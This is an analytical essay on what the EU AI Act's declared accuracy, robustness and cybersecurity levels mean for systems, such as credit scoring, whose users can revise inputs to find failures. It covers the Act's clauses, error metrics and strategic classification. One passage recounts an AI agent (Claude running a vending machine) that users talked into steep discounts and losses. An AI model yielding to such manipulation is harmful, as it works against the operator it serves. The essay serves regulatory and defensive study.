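# What declared accuracy and robustness levels mean for AI systems whose users can search for failing inputs

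## The duty to declare accuracy, and the people who can look for failures

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires companies that sell AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that scores loan applicants, to state how accurate those systems are. The provision, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires the accuracy figure to appear in the product's instructions. A declaration is this accuracy statement and whatever the seller must state about robustness (how well the system copes with errors, faults and unusual inputs) and cybersecurity (how well it withstands attack).

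A declared accuracy figure usually comes from a test in which the developer runs the system on a fixed set of cases with known answers and counts the mistakes. Once the system is in use, people supply the cases, and some of them benefit when the system gets their case wrong. If they can try several versions of an input and keep the one that works, errors may be more frequent in their cases than in the test.

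### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes how it regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The Act bans a few practices and allows high-risk systems onto the market if they meet certain conditions, including a suitable level of accuracy.

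A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or the purpose it serves. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product requires third-party assessment. Annex III lists sensitive areas of use, which the law firm Arthur Cox gives as biometrics, policing, border control and asylum, justice and democratic processes, critical infrastructure, education, employment, and access to essential services.

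Credit scoring comes under essential services because, according to *Recital 58* of the Act, such systems determine people's access to financial resources. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that turns a person's payment behaviour and income into a number to support decisions on consumer credit or a mortgage, which is high-risk, while a system that only values the collateral is not. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* points out that fraud detection is also outside the credit-scoring entry. A lender may therefore run a high-risk score with a declared accuracy next to a fraud filter that needs no declaration under this entry, even where the filter is the part that catches invented details. These boundaries may still change slightly, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*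 (2026) went out for comment in May 2026, ahead of a final version.

Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers, both defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. A software house that sells a scoring system is a provider, and the bank that buys it is a deployer. A bank that builds a system and runs it under its own name is both. The loan applicant is an affected person, meaning someone about whom the system produces an output, rather than a provider or deployer.

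Instructions for use are the information a provider gives the deployer, above all about what the system is for and how to use it properly. The provider also writes fuller technical documentation, but for national authorities and for notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess certain systems. A bank deciding how far to trust a score therefore works mainly from the instructions. Even these do not always reach those who rely on the output. In one of the European Commission's examples, a credit agency runs a scoring system and shares the scores with others, who use them to decide on loans, housing or telecommunication contracts. The agency is the deployer, so a lender that receives the scores may never see the error rate that came with the system.

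For most Annex III systems, no outsider has to check the declared figure before sale. Conformity assessment, the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, involves a notified body only in some cases. Among Annex III systems, the only such cases are currently biometric systems, according to a recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance and declares a figure from a test it chose.

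### What the Act leaves to standards

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no specific rate, and it leaves methods of measurement to later work. Much of the technical detail is to come from harmonised standards, which European standardisation organisations draft at the Commission's request. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in the Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. A provider may show compliance some other way, but then has to make the whole case itself. The Act also provides for common specifications, which are technical specifications that give providers another way to comply.

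Standards can thus settle much of what a declared percentage means by fixing which cases go into the test, what counts as an error and how many attempts each case gets. But the presumption applies only to what a standard covers. If a standard prescribed how to draw a sample and compute an error rate, but did not address people who revise an input and submit it again, a provider that followed it would have the presumption for sampling and calculation, while the question of resubmission would remain open.

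### When the duty begins

As of December 2026 the duty to declare does not yet bind anyone, in large part because standards are late. The law firm Cooley gives the original deadlines as 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union moved both with the Digital Omnibus, which amended Article 113 of the Act to set 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of a product law in Annex I. The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The reasons given in its recitals for the delay are the lack of standards, common specifications and guidance, and the slow establishment of national authorities.

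A credit-scoring system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly from that date on. This exemption covers the type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling others of the same design without new obligations. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. For some years, a bank may therefore be choosing between two comparable scoring products, only one of which has a declared accuracy.

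The rules for regulated products are less settled. Under the Omnibus, most high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission may limit individual requirements, including those on accuracy, where a product law already gives equivalent protection.

### Searchable systems

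A system is searchable if someone can submit many inputs to it, observe the results and keep the inputs that fail. An input fails when the system gives the wrong output for it, and this wrong output may be the one the person wanted.

High-risk systems differ widely in how easily people can search for their failures. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that assesses life insurance applications from what applicants report about their health, family history, occupation and habits. If the insurer allows it, an applicant can complete the form twice, with different answers about smoking, and compare the terms. Another example is a system that predicts how a wildfire will spread and dispatches crews. It will make mistakes, but hardly anyone can choose its inputs, see the output and try again. Its error rate on past fires is a fair guide to its future errors if future fires resemble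 past ones. The insurer also has to worry that applicants will change their answers in response to the system's output.

Searching takes no technical skill and need not involve a lie. An applicant who is refused €15,000 and then asks for €12,000 is searching, even if all the information they give is true. Approving the second request is an error only if the smaller loan should also have been refused. An applicant who leaves out a debt on the second try is searching too, and so is a broker who has learnt from several hundred files which job titles help an application.

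How far users get in a search for failures depends heavily on how easy each attempt is. A free web form that answers in seconds allows dozens of attempts in an evening. A fee, an identity check or a six-month wait after each refusal would reduce that to a few.

Visible results also help people search for failing inputs, and detailed results help more than a bare yes or no. An applicant who is simply refused learns only that this version did not work. A score also shows whether a change brought the application closer to approval. If shortening the loan from five years to three raises the score from 540 to 575, and approval starts at 600, the applicant has a good idea what to try next. Lenders have decent reasons to show this much detail, since honest applicants want to know how to qualify. The European Commission describes such a tool, which gives applicants live feedback on how specific answers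 may influence their chance of approval. It falls outside the high-risk entry for credit scoring as long as it plays no part in the scoring itself. Someone searching for failures could use it to test answers without submitting an application. The tool's provider owes no accuracy declaration under that entry, but the tool may change how far people can rely on the scoring system's declaration.

People also share what they find, so a cap on attempts per person offers little protection. If each applicant has five attempts, a forum with a thousand applicants has five thousand in total, and members who never tested anything can copy the answers that worked.

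The lender's caps become mostly ineffective once somebody has a copy to practise on. The copy might be the same product at another lender, the software itself if the provider distributes it, or an imitation trained on collected answers. Where an agency sells one score to many businesses, someone can use an application for a phone contract to practise for a mortgage application.

### A hypothetical credit-scoring system

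A hypothetical provider sells a credit-scoring system and declares that the system approves 2% of the applications it should refuse. These are applications the lender would turn down if it knew all the facts. The provider measured the rate on 10,000 such applications, of which the system approved 200. A bank buys the system and puts it behind an online form, where applicants can change their details and apply again.

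The 2% is the share of applications deserving refusal that the system approved in the test. It is not a share of all applications or of all approvals, and it doesn't measure how often the system turns away creditworthy people. The provider ran each of the 10,000 applications through the system once, and none was a second draft that its writer had prepared after seeing the first one fail. The bank will receive such second drafts, so people who should be refused may get loans more than 2% of the time, even if the provider ran its test carefully and reported it correctly.

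Such a declaration can be read in three ways. On the average-case reading, the system wrongly approves about 2% of the applications it should refuse, provided they come from the same population as those in the test. On the worst-case reading, no input in a specified set makes the system fail. For example, no change to the stated job title ever turns a deserved refusal into an approval. On the reading relative to a stated attacker, the figure is the rate at which an applicant with a described goal, knowledge, access and budget obtains a loan that the bank should have withheld. That applicant might, for example, be limited to five applications in a month and have no inside information.

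The provider chose the test, but the bank can't control who fills in the form. Given how the provider arrived at the number, which of these readings does a declaration support, and which does the deployer need?

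## What the AI Act asks providers to state, and whose attacks it covers

Article 15(3) of the Act creates the duty to declare, but only for accuracy. The provider must put the levels of accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions. A metric is the formula that turns test results into a number, such as the share of bad applications that the system approves. A provider that read only Article 15(3) could therefore name the metric, write "2%" and declare nothing about robustness or cybersecurity.

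Article 13 lists what the instructions must contain. Under Article 13(3)(b)(ii), the provider must state levels of robustness and cybersecurity as well as accuracy. The provider must have "tested and validated" the system against all three levels, and they must be levels "which can be expected". The provider must also state any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect them.

The 2026 amendments did not change these wordings. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an edition of the Act that marks every change, shows none in the text of Articles 9, 13 and 15. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, also leaves Annex IV unchanged.

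### Tested levels and expected levels

Article 13 treats one figure as both the level a system reached in past tests and the level to expect in future use. This does no harm where the cases in use resemble the test cases, as they may for the wildfire system. When a bank's customers apply through an online form, their applications can come to differ from those in the test. Suppose the hypothetical provider's tested level is 2%, and the bank finds after a year that 4% of the applications it should have refused got through. The 2% figure would still correctly describe the test, but it would have been the wrong level to expect for the bank's future customers.

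The word "expected" suggests an average. In statistics an expected value is a mean, and in ordinary speech it is what a buyer can reasonably count on. In neither sense is it a guarantee for every input, and neither sense involves an attacker. An average also depends on the population it is taken over, which the Act partly determines. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider gives in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider that advertises scoring for online applications should therefore declare the error rate it expects among people who apply online, including those who revise their applications. If the provider instead describes a system in which branch staff enter figures from checked payslips, a bank that puts it behind a web form is using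 it outside the conditions that the 2% covers.

The phrase "against which" also leaves unclear whether providers must state a target or a measured result. People test a system against a target, and Article 9(8) requires targets, in the form of "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Suppose a provider decided beforehand to accept up to 3% wrong approvals, and then measured 2%. Read closely, Article 13 calls for the 3%, although most buyers would assume that a declared figure had been measured. A bank comparing two products needs to know which kind of figure each provider has stated.

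The duty to state circumstances is the closest the Act comes to requiring a warning that users may search for failing inputs. Anyone who sells a scoring system for online use can foresee that refused applicants will change their details and apply again, which can affect accuracy. The clause covers only circumstances that are "known and foreseeable", so a provider that never studied resubmission might object that it has nothing to report. The neighbouring clause, Article 13(3)(b)(iii), uses "known or foreseeable". Lawmakers are unlikely to have meant to reward providers for not looking, and Article 13(2) requires the instructions to be complete and correct. The bigger weakness is that the provider can name the circumstance without quantifying its effect. "Accuracy may be lower where applicants can revise and resubmit" would probably be enough, and the bank still couldn't tell whether to plan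 for 3% or 30%.

Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, help to interpret its articles but do not create duties. The European Commission's *Recital 74* uses the same forward-looking phrase, the "expected level of performance metrics", and urges providers to avoid misleading statements. Stating 2% without qualification for a product sold for open web forms would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

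Article 13 also requires the provider to give information about the test data, and about performance for particular groups of people, only "when appropriate". If the provider decides that this information isn't appropriate, the bank receives a percentage without learning who the 10,000 applicants were.

### The evidence that goes to the authorities

Annex IV requires more detail in the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4*, the provider must state the degrees of accuracy for the groups on which it intends the system to be used, and "the overall expected level of accuracy in relation to its ...". The word "overall" makes this the clearest average-case wording in the Act.

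The provider must also document how it tested. The relevant points of Annex IV, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and signed and dated test reports. An authority reading these would see that each of the 10,000 applications went through the system only once. The separate entry for cybersecurity is just "cybersecurity measures put in place", so a provider could list a limit on attempts without showing how well it works. But the entry on metrics also covers the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, so an authority could still ask for the results of attack tests.

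Annex IV also requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics suit the system. An authority could therefore ask why a provider measured a product for open web forms with one attempt per applicant. Smaller providers may supply all of this in a simplified form, and the Omnibus extended that option to companies somewhat above the usual size limit for small and medium-sized firms.

### Thresholds and acceptable risk

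Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. Its testing clause refers to "probabilistic thresholds", which implies that a system will fail at some rate. Article 9(5) implies the same by requiring that the risk remaining after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgement. For a credit-scoring system, which needs no outside assessment before sale, the provider makes the first judgement.

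A provider may prove that no input in some set causes a failure, but these clauses don't require it to. They also allow thresholds other than an average error rate. Both "at most 3% wrong approvals" and "at most one in twenty applicants with five attempts obtains a loan that the bank should refuse" are probabilistic thresholds. The second limits the attack success rate, which is the share of targets on which an attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts. A provider that tested against it would give the bank a far more useful figure, but Article 9 lets the provider choose any threshold appropriate to the system's purpose.

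Article 10, on data, might give an authority a better basis for pushing providers towards such tests. Test data must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, to the extent that the intended purpose requires it. The behavioural setting of an online form includes people revising refused applications, so an authority could fairly argue that the test data should contain some revised applications. A provider could reply that Article 10 only requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and that a large sample of past applications meets this requirement.

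### Accident and attack

Article 15 puts robustness and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares both with the vocabulary of machine-learning research and finds that the law divides failures by intention. Robustness, in Article 15(4), concerns "errors, faults or inconsistencies" that nobody meant to cause, such as a system misreading the slightly different images from a hospital's new X-ray machine. Cybersecurity, in Article 15(5), concerns deliberate attempts to change what the system does, such as altering an image's pixels so that the system misreads it.

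Researchers call resistance to accidental changes non-adversarial robustness and resistance to deliberate changes adversarial robustness. The Act treats adversarial robustness as cybersecurity. Article 15(5) confirms this by listing "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. Recital 75, on robustness, gives different examples, which *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) quotes as "errors, faults, inconsistencies, unexpected situations".

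Nolte and colleagues trace the division to the drafting of the Act. In the 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds, resilience to attack was part of technical robustness. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the Act in 2021, but Recital 27 still includes it in technical robustness.

A bank's engineers could easily misread a declared robustness level. The level in the instructions may show how well the system handles blurred scans and empty fields, but not how well it withstands applicants who are trying to beat it. That information belongs under cybersecurity, where the engineers may find a list of security measures instead of a rate.

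The legal boundary is not entirely clear, because the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 includes accidental events in its definition of cyber threats, and the AI Act accepts certificates issued under that law as evidence of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues see a conflict between the two laws' definitions. The Omnibus has now added Article 42(3), which similarly treats systems as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if they meet the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of products with digital elements. A recital limits this to requirements that the product's declaration of conformity covers, and recital 77 of the AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds that the assessment should consider adversarial attacks. Article 42(3) applies only to Article 15, so Article 13 still requires the provider to tell the bank the system's cybersecurity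 level.

### How strict the two duties are

High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the robustness duty, which covers errors and faults, is slightly stricter than the duty covering attacks. They reason that providers can mostly control errors and faults but can't control which methods attackers choose, so the law can fairly require less of providers against attacks.

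The wording could as easily support the opposite conclusion. A duty qualified by "as possible" requires less where less can be achieved. A plain duty to be resilient has no such limit, and taken alone it would come close to a worst-case requirement, because a single successful attack would breach it. The next sentence of Article 15(5) prevents this by requiring technical solutions that are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues take this to mean that the law doesn't expect complete resistance, since nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers adapt to each defence.

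Their argument from control is only partly convincing. Article 15(4) also covers the system's operating environment and its interactions with people, and the provider cannot control much of either. But the provider can do quite a lot against an applicant who searches, for instance by building in a limit on attempts or keeping the score off the screen. The kind of measure required supports their conclusion better, though they don't use it for this purpose. Article 15(4) calls for "technical and organisational measures", while Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions. A rule that staff must phone anyone who applies three times in a week is organisational, so it counts towards robustness but, under the Act's wording, not towards cybersecurity.

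The practical difference is probably small, because both duties come under the "appropriate" level in Article 15(1), and the provider may weigh both against the system's purpose, the state of the art and the acceptable remaining risk. Nolte and colleagues accept these limits for robustness too. The phrase "as possible" also gives providers no way to work out what percentage to declare.

### Whether applicants and staff count as attackers

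Article 15(5) covers "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance "by exploiting system vulnerabilities". The Act defines neither "unauthorised" nor "third party". A third party could be anyone other than the provider and the deployer, which would include every loan applicant, or only someone outside the transaction, which would exclude them all. "Unauthorised" could mean that someone has no permission to use the application form, or that they have permission but use it in a forbidden way.

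Article 15(5) uses the word "unauthorised", and because the article is binding, its wording carries more weight than the alternatives used elsewhere. Recital 76, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to "malicious third parties", and a recital of the Omnibus refers only to "attacks by third parties". Nolte and colleagues use "malicious" even where they quote Article 15(5). Because malice depends on a person's motive rather than their permission, a security researcher who probes the system unasked in order to warn the bank is unauthorised but not malicious.

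The rules on reasonably foreseeable misuse may still cover people who are not attackers in this sense. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. The provider must assess the risks of such misuse under Article 9 and describe the relevant circumstances in the instructions. But these duties concern risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. When a bank lends to someone who cannot repay, much of the damage is the bank's own financial loss, which these duties do not cover. The misuse rules would matter more for a border-control system, where fooling the software could put people in danger.

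Article 15(5) clearly covers an outside hacker who gets into the bank's scoring service with a stolen password, runs thousands of invented applications and sells the answers that work. The hacker is both unauthorised and a third party, and the article applies to the theft of access as well as to the inputs designed to mislead the model.

An applicant who rewords a truthful form is harder to place. Suppose she works in a bar, applies as a "barmaid" and is refused. She also supervises two colleagues, so she applies again as a "hospitality supervisor", and the system approves a loan that the bank would have refused had it known all the facts. The bank invited her to apply and everything she wrote is true, so she is hardly unauthorised. She isn't misusing the system either, because the form is meant for loan applications. Article 15(4) fits best, because it mentions interaction with "natural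 persons", and opposite results for two true descriptions of one person are an inconsistency in the plain sense of the word. However, she changed her wording on purpose. If Article 15(4) covered only unintended causes, as Nolte and colleagues hold, neither paragraph would protect the bank here. But the text of Article 15(4) contains no such restriction, so the better view is that her case belongs under robustness.

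An applicant who states a monthly income of €3,400 when he earns €2,400 is allowed to use the form but not to make false statements on it, so whether he is "unauthorised" depends on which meaning of the word a court prefers. The word "malicious" in recital 76 would favour including him. It is less clear that he exploits a vulnerability of the system, because the system scored the stated income correctly and the weakness is that nobody checked it. He would look much more like an attacker if he submitted ten invented incomes to find the lowest one that passes. His lie also fits the definition of misuse fairly well, since it defeats the purpose of the score and every lender can foresee it, but the limits on the kinds of risk still apply.

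Nolte and colleagues count a vulnerability as specific to AI if it would disappear once fixed, human-written rules replaced the model. The bar worker's rewording exploits such a vulnerability, because a simple rule about income and debts would give her the same answer twice. The liar's false income does not, because the rule would accept it just as readily. Article 15(5) is about AI-specific vulnerabilities, but the honest bar worker is not the kind of person it describes, while the liar nearly is.

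The clearest gap in Article 15(5) is attacks by the bank's own employees. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans might keep re-entering a refused application with small changes until it passes. She breaks the bank's rules, but she works under its authority and so is not a third party in the usual sense. Her conduct is foreseeable misuse, and Article 26(1) requires the bank to take measures to ensure that its staff follow the instructions. If she copies the model and sells it, the buyers are third parties, and Article 15(5) covers their attempts.

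### The broader reading in *Regulating AI Agents*

Gardhouse and colleagues include all of these people. They say Article 15 requires a system to keep operating as intended when "users or third parties" deliberately try to get round its safeguards. They call this robustness, whereas Nolte and colleagues would call it cybersecurity. They then quote Article 15(5), which refers more narrowly to "unauthorised third parties", and do not explain their basis for including users.

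Their main example shows why someone would want the security duty to cover users. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and employees talked it into steep discounts. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A vending machine is not a high-risk system, but a lender that let an AI agent handle loan applications would deal with similar customers. They would be entitled to talk to the agent, so a security duty limited to intruders would leave out the people most likely to cause losses.

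The Omnibus offers some support for reading Article 15(5) to cover a system's own users. Its ban on certain systems that generate intimate images without consent treats foreseeable circumvention of safeguards "without significant technical modification" as part of foreseeable misuse. That wording describes an ordinary user who tries one request after another until something works. But the Omnibus left Article 15(5) unchanged. If every user counted as an unauthorised third party, the word "unauthorised" would be redundant, so a court that wanted to protect deployers against their own users would find it easier to rely on Article 15(4).

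Until a court or a standard settles the matter, a provider can defend a cybersecurity level that it tested only against outsiders. The bank therefore has to find out which attackers the provider considered. Its best basis for asking is Article 13(3)(b)(ii), which requires the provider to state circumstances that may affect the declared levels, whether an intruder, an applicant or a loan officer causes the drop in accuracy.

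The table gives the reading that the words of each clause fit best. None of them requires a worst-case guarantee.

| Clause | What it covers | Best-fitting reading |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(1) | "Appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | None in particular |
| Article 15(3) | Accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions | Average-case |
| Article 13(3)(b)(ii), accuracy | The tested and expected level | Average-case, under the stated conditions of use |
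| Article 13(3)(b)(ii), robustness | The tested and expected level | Average-case, on faulty or unusual inputs |
| Article 13(3)(b)(ii), cybersecurity | The tested and expected level | Relative to an attacker, whom the clause does not require the provider to describe |
| Article 13(3)(b)(iii) | Circumstances that create risks, including misuse | Relative to an attacker where the misuse is deliberate, but without a rate |
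| Article 9(5) | Acceptable remaining risk | Average-case or relative to an attacker |
| Article 9(8) | Testing against probabilistic thresholds | Average-case or relative to an attacker |
| Article 15(4) and recital 75 | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Average-case, on faulty or unusual inputs |
| Article 15(5) and recital 76 | Resilience to attacks by third parties | Relative to an attacker |
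| Annex IV, accuracy entries | Overall expected accuracy and accuracy for groups | Average-case |
| Annex IV, cybersecurity entry | Security measures in place | Relative to an attacker, but without a rate |
| Recital 74 | Expected level of performance metrics | Average-case |

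## What average-case accuracy measures

Average-case accuracy is the share of inputs from a particular population for which a system gives the correct output. This population is called the reference distribution, and the provider draws its test cases from it. For a system f and a reference distribution D, average-case accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y for an input x and its correct answer y drawn at random from D. The error rate is one minus that probability. The hypothetical provider's 2% is an error rate of this kind, and its D contains only applications that a lender should refuse.

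The provider has to estimate this probability by running the system on a sample and counting mistakes, because D includes far more applications than the provider collected.

### From a sample to a percentage

The provider found 200 wrong approvals in 10,000 cases, a rate of 2%. Another 10,000 cases from the same population might have given 185 or 220. The standard error measures how much an estimate varies from sample to sample. For a proportion p in n cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) = 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of 2%, from about 1.7% to 2.3%. If the provider repeated the test on many fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A test with 20 errors in 1,000 cases would also give 2%, but with a wider interval of 1.1% to 2.9%.

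The interval covers only sampling error. The calculation assumes that the provider drew the cases independently from the reference distribution and knew the right answer to each. It does not account for changes in who applies or how they fill in the form. If applicants learn to leave out a debt, the true rate at the bank could rise to 6% while the interval still ran from 1.7% to 2.3%. A million test cases of the same kind would narrow the interval to between 1.97% and 2.03%, but it would still describe only the old population.

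Even without such a change, a percentage can measure two different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes them for tests of language models, but the distinction applies to any test set. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in the population. A bank needs the generalized figure because its applicants will not be the 10,000 in the provider's test set.

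The wider population is also hard to define for credit scoring. A provider usually learns that an application should have been refused when the borrower fails to repay, which can only happen if a lender approved the loan. The test cases may therefore come mostly from people whom an earlier lender approved, and include few applicants whom every lender refused.

### Which errors the figure counts

In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of outputs that are correct. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, show that a buyer can learn little from this figure. They analyse four choices behind any accuracy figure under the AI Act: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what level to accept. Their running example is software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and they begin with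 an app whose makers claimed 99.8% accuracy.

Melanoma is rare. If two in every thousand people had it, a program that always answered "no melanoma" would be right 99.8% of the time but miss every case. The news headline that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite gave 99.8% as the app's accuracy in "ruling out cancer", which probably means how often a negative result is right. The program that always answers "no melanoma" would also score 99.8% on this narrower measure.

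In *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, Davenport gives an example with two tests for a cancer that 1% of people have. Test A always says no. Test B flags everyone who has the cancer and 2% of those who don't. Test A has an error rate of 1% and test B has one of 1.98%, so test A is more accurate even though it never detects the cancer. Other common metrics, calculated from the same assumptions, rank test B higher.

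| Metric | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: correct results out of all results | 99% | 98.02% |
| Recall: share of cancers found | 0% | 100% |
| Precision: share of alarms that are right | No alarms | About 34% |
| Balanced accuracy: average of the scores for people with and without cancer | 50% | 99% |

The credit provider avoided this problem by testing only on applications that deserved refusal, so easy approvals could not lower the error rate. But its metric ignores wrong refusals, so a system that refused everybody would have a wrong-approval rate of 0%.

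While the Act was still a proposal, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected in early 2022 that the text relied on accuracy metrics incorrectly. *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request* (Shrishak, 2023) explains that a cancer detector can have high accuracy and still miss a fatal number of cases. The Commission responded in its May 2023 request to the European standards bodies for AI standards, which defined accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. Shrishak welcomed this definition but still found the word "accuracy" misleading.

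The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced the first request, keeps the definition. It describes statistical accuracy as "one of several possible metrics" and requests standards under which providers choose, declare and reliably measure metrics that suit their system's risks. Test A fails under this definition whatever its percentage, because its task is to find cancers. The broad definition also suits a law that covers so many products. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, points out that speed could count as part of accuracy in a connected car, where a slow answer can cause harm, but need not count where delay is harmless.

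The definition does not specify the population on which a provider must demonstrate the capability, so it leaves open whether an online scoring system's task includes handling revised applications.

### Balancing metrics and choosing test cases

A provider with several metrics may want to merge them. A common choice is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either one is low. Test B has an F1 of about 0.50, as does a test with 50% precision and 50% recall, which misses half of all cancers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that separate metrics give deployers and auditors a clearer view, although someone then has to set an acceptable level for each. Annex IV requires a breakdown by groups of people but does not mention one by type of error. The researchers think the same reasoning may apply to both.

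The choice of test cases also involves judgement. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps chosen characteristics in the same proportions across the training and test data. Doing this for sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis together takes a very large dataset, so developers often match each characteristic separately. The test set may then have the right number of women and the right number of Black patients but hardly any Black women, which makes the overall score weak evidence of how accurate the system is for them.

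When a dataset includes several photographs of one patient, splitting it by photograph can put that patient in both the training and test data, which makes the result a poorer guide to performance on new patients. Splitting by patient avoids this but makes it harder to balance the characteristics of the images. Credit providers face a similar decision about people who applied more than once. Removing repeat applications as duplicates gives a tidier sample but discards the provider's best evidence of how the system handles a revised application.

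Statistical methods can't make up for cases missing from the data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend considering uncertainty, and the usual way to estimate it is bootstrapping, in which the developer draws many test sets from the available data and measures how much the score varies. These sets all come from the same data, so the variation doesn't measure how the system would perform on applicants who are missing from it.

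### What level is high enough

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the acceptable level of accuracy depends on how the system is used. Software that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-ups should outperform dermatologists, but a lower level may be enough for software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner. They doubt that standards will settle these questions, and expect even the draft European accuracy standard to deal mainly with procedure.

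Schnurr proposes a more general rule in a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include regulators, universities and companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters. He takes the Act's phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art" to mean the alternatives in common use for the same task. Under his rule, a high-risk system should be at least as accurate as the average human or, if a better non-AI system is in common use, as that system. Other AI systems would raise the required accuracy only once their own accuracy had been established for a reasonable time and was no longer exceptional. Otherwise, one outstanding product could immediately make all its competitors unlawful.

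A provider that met this benchmark could benefit from a presumption of conformity. One that fell short could still sell its system if it proved that the benefits to society outweighed the risks of lower accuracy. Where nobody can measure accuracy properly, for example because the right answer is unknown, Schnurr suggests asking whether the system is accurate enough to avoid putting its intended users at risk.

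The rule settles one of the questions that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise, whether to compare a system with the average human or the best one. It is harder to apply when a system does better than people on one metric and worse on another. The result also depends on how the comparison is run. A loan officer who sees the same applicant for the third time in a week, with a different income each time, will probably become suspicious. A comparison that gives the officer and the software 10,000 unconnected files does not measure this human advantage.

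Schnurr cautions that accuracy "only reflects some form of average performance", and that even a very accurate system will be highly uncertain about some inputs. He recommends that systems report their uncertainty for each output, so that staff can check the doubtful ones. This should catch some ordinary errors, but it protects less against someone who searches for failing inputs, because a model can be confidently wrong, and an applicant who sees the confidence level gets another hint about what to change.

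### When applicants respond to the system

So far the reference distribution has been a fixed population that a provider samples well or badly. But the population can depend on the system when people have something to gain from its output. A wildfire model doesn't change how forests burn, but a school's admissions model may lead parents to change what they own.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the number of books in a home, which correlates strongly with a child's success at school. A model trained on past pupils would therefore give it weight. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with cheap unread books, which makes the number a much weaker predictor of their children's success.

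Hardt and colleagues model classification as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier f, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each input. The Contestant has a true input x and submits the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y), where c(x, y) is the cost of changing x to y. Since going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, a Contestant whose true input would be rejected changes it only if some accepted y has c(x, y) below 2. The Jury's score is the probability that its decision on the submitted input matches the right answer for the original one, so it is still an average, but over inputs that people have adapted to the classifier.

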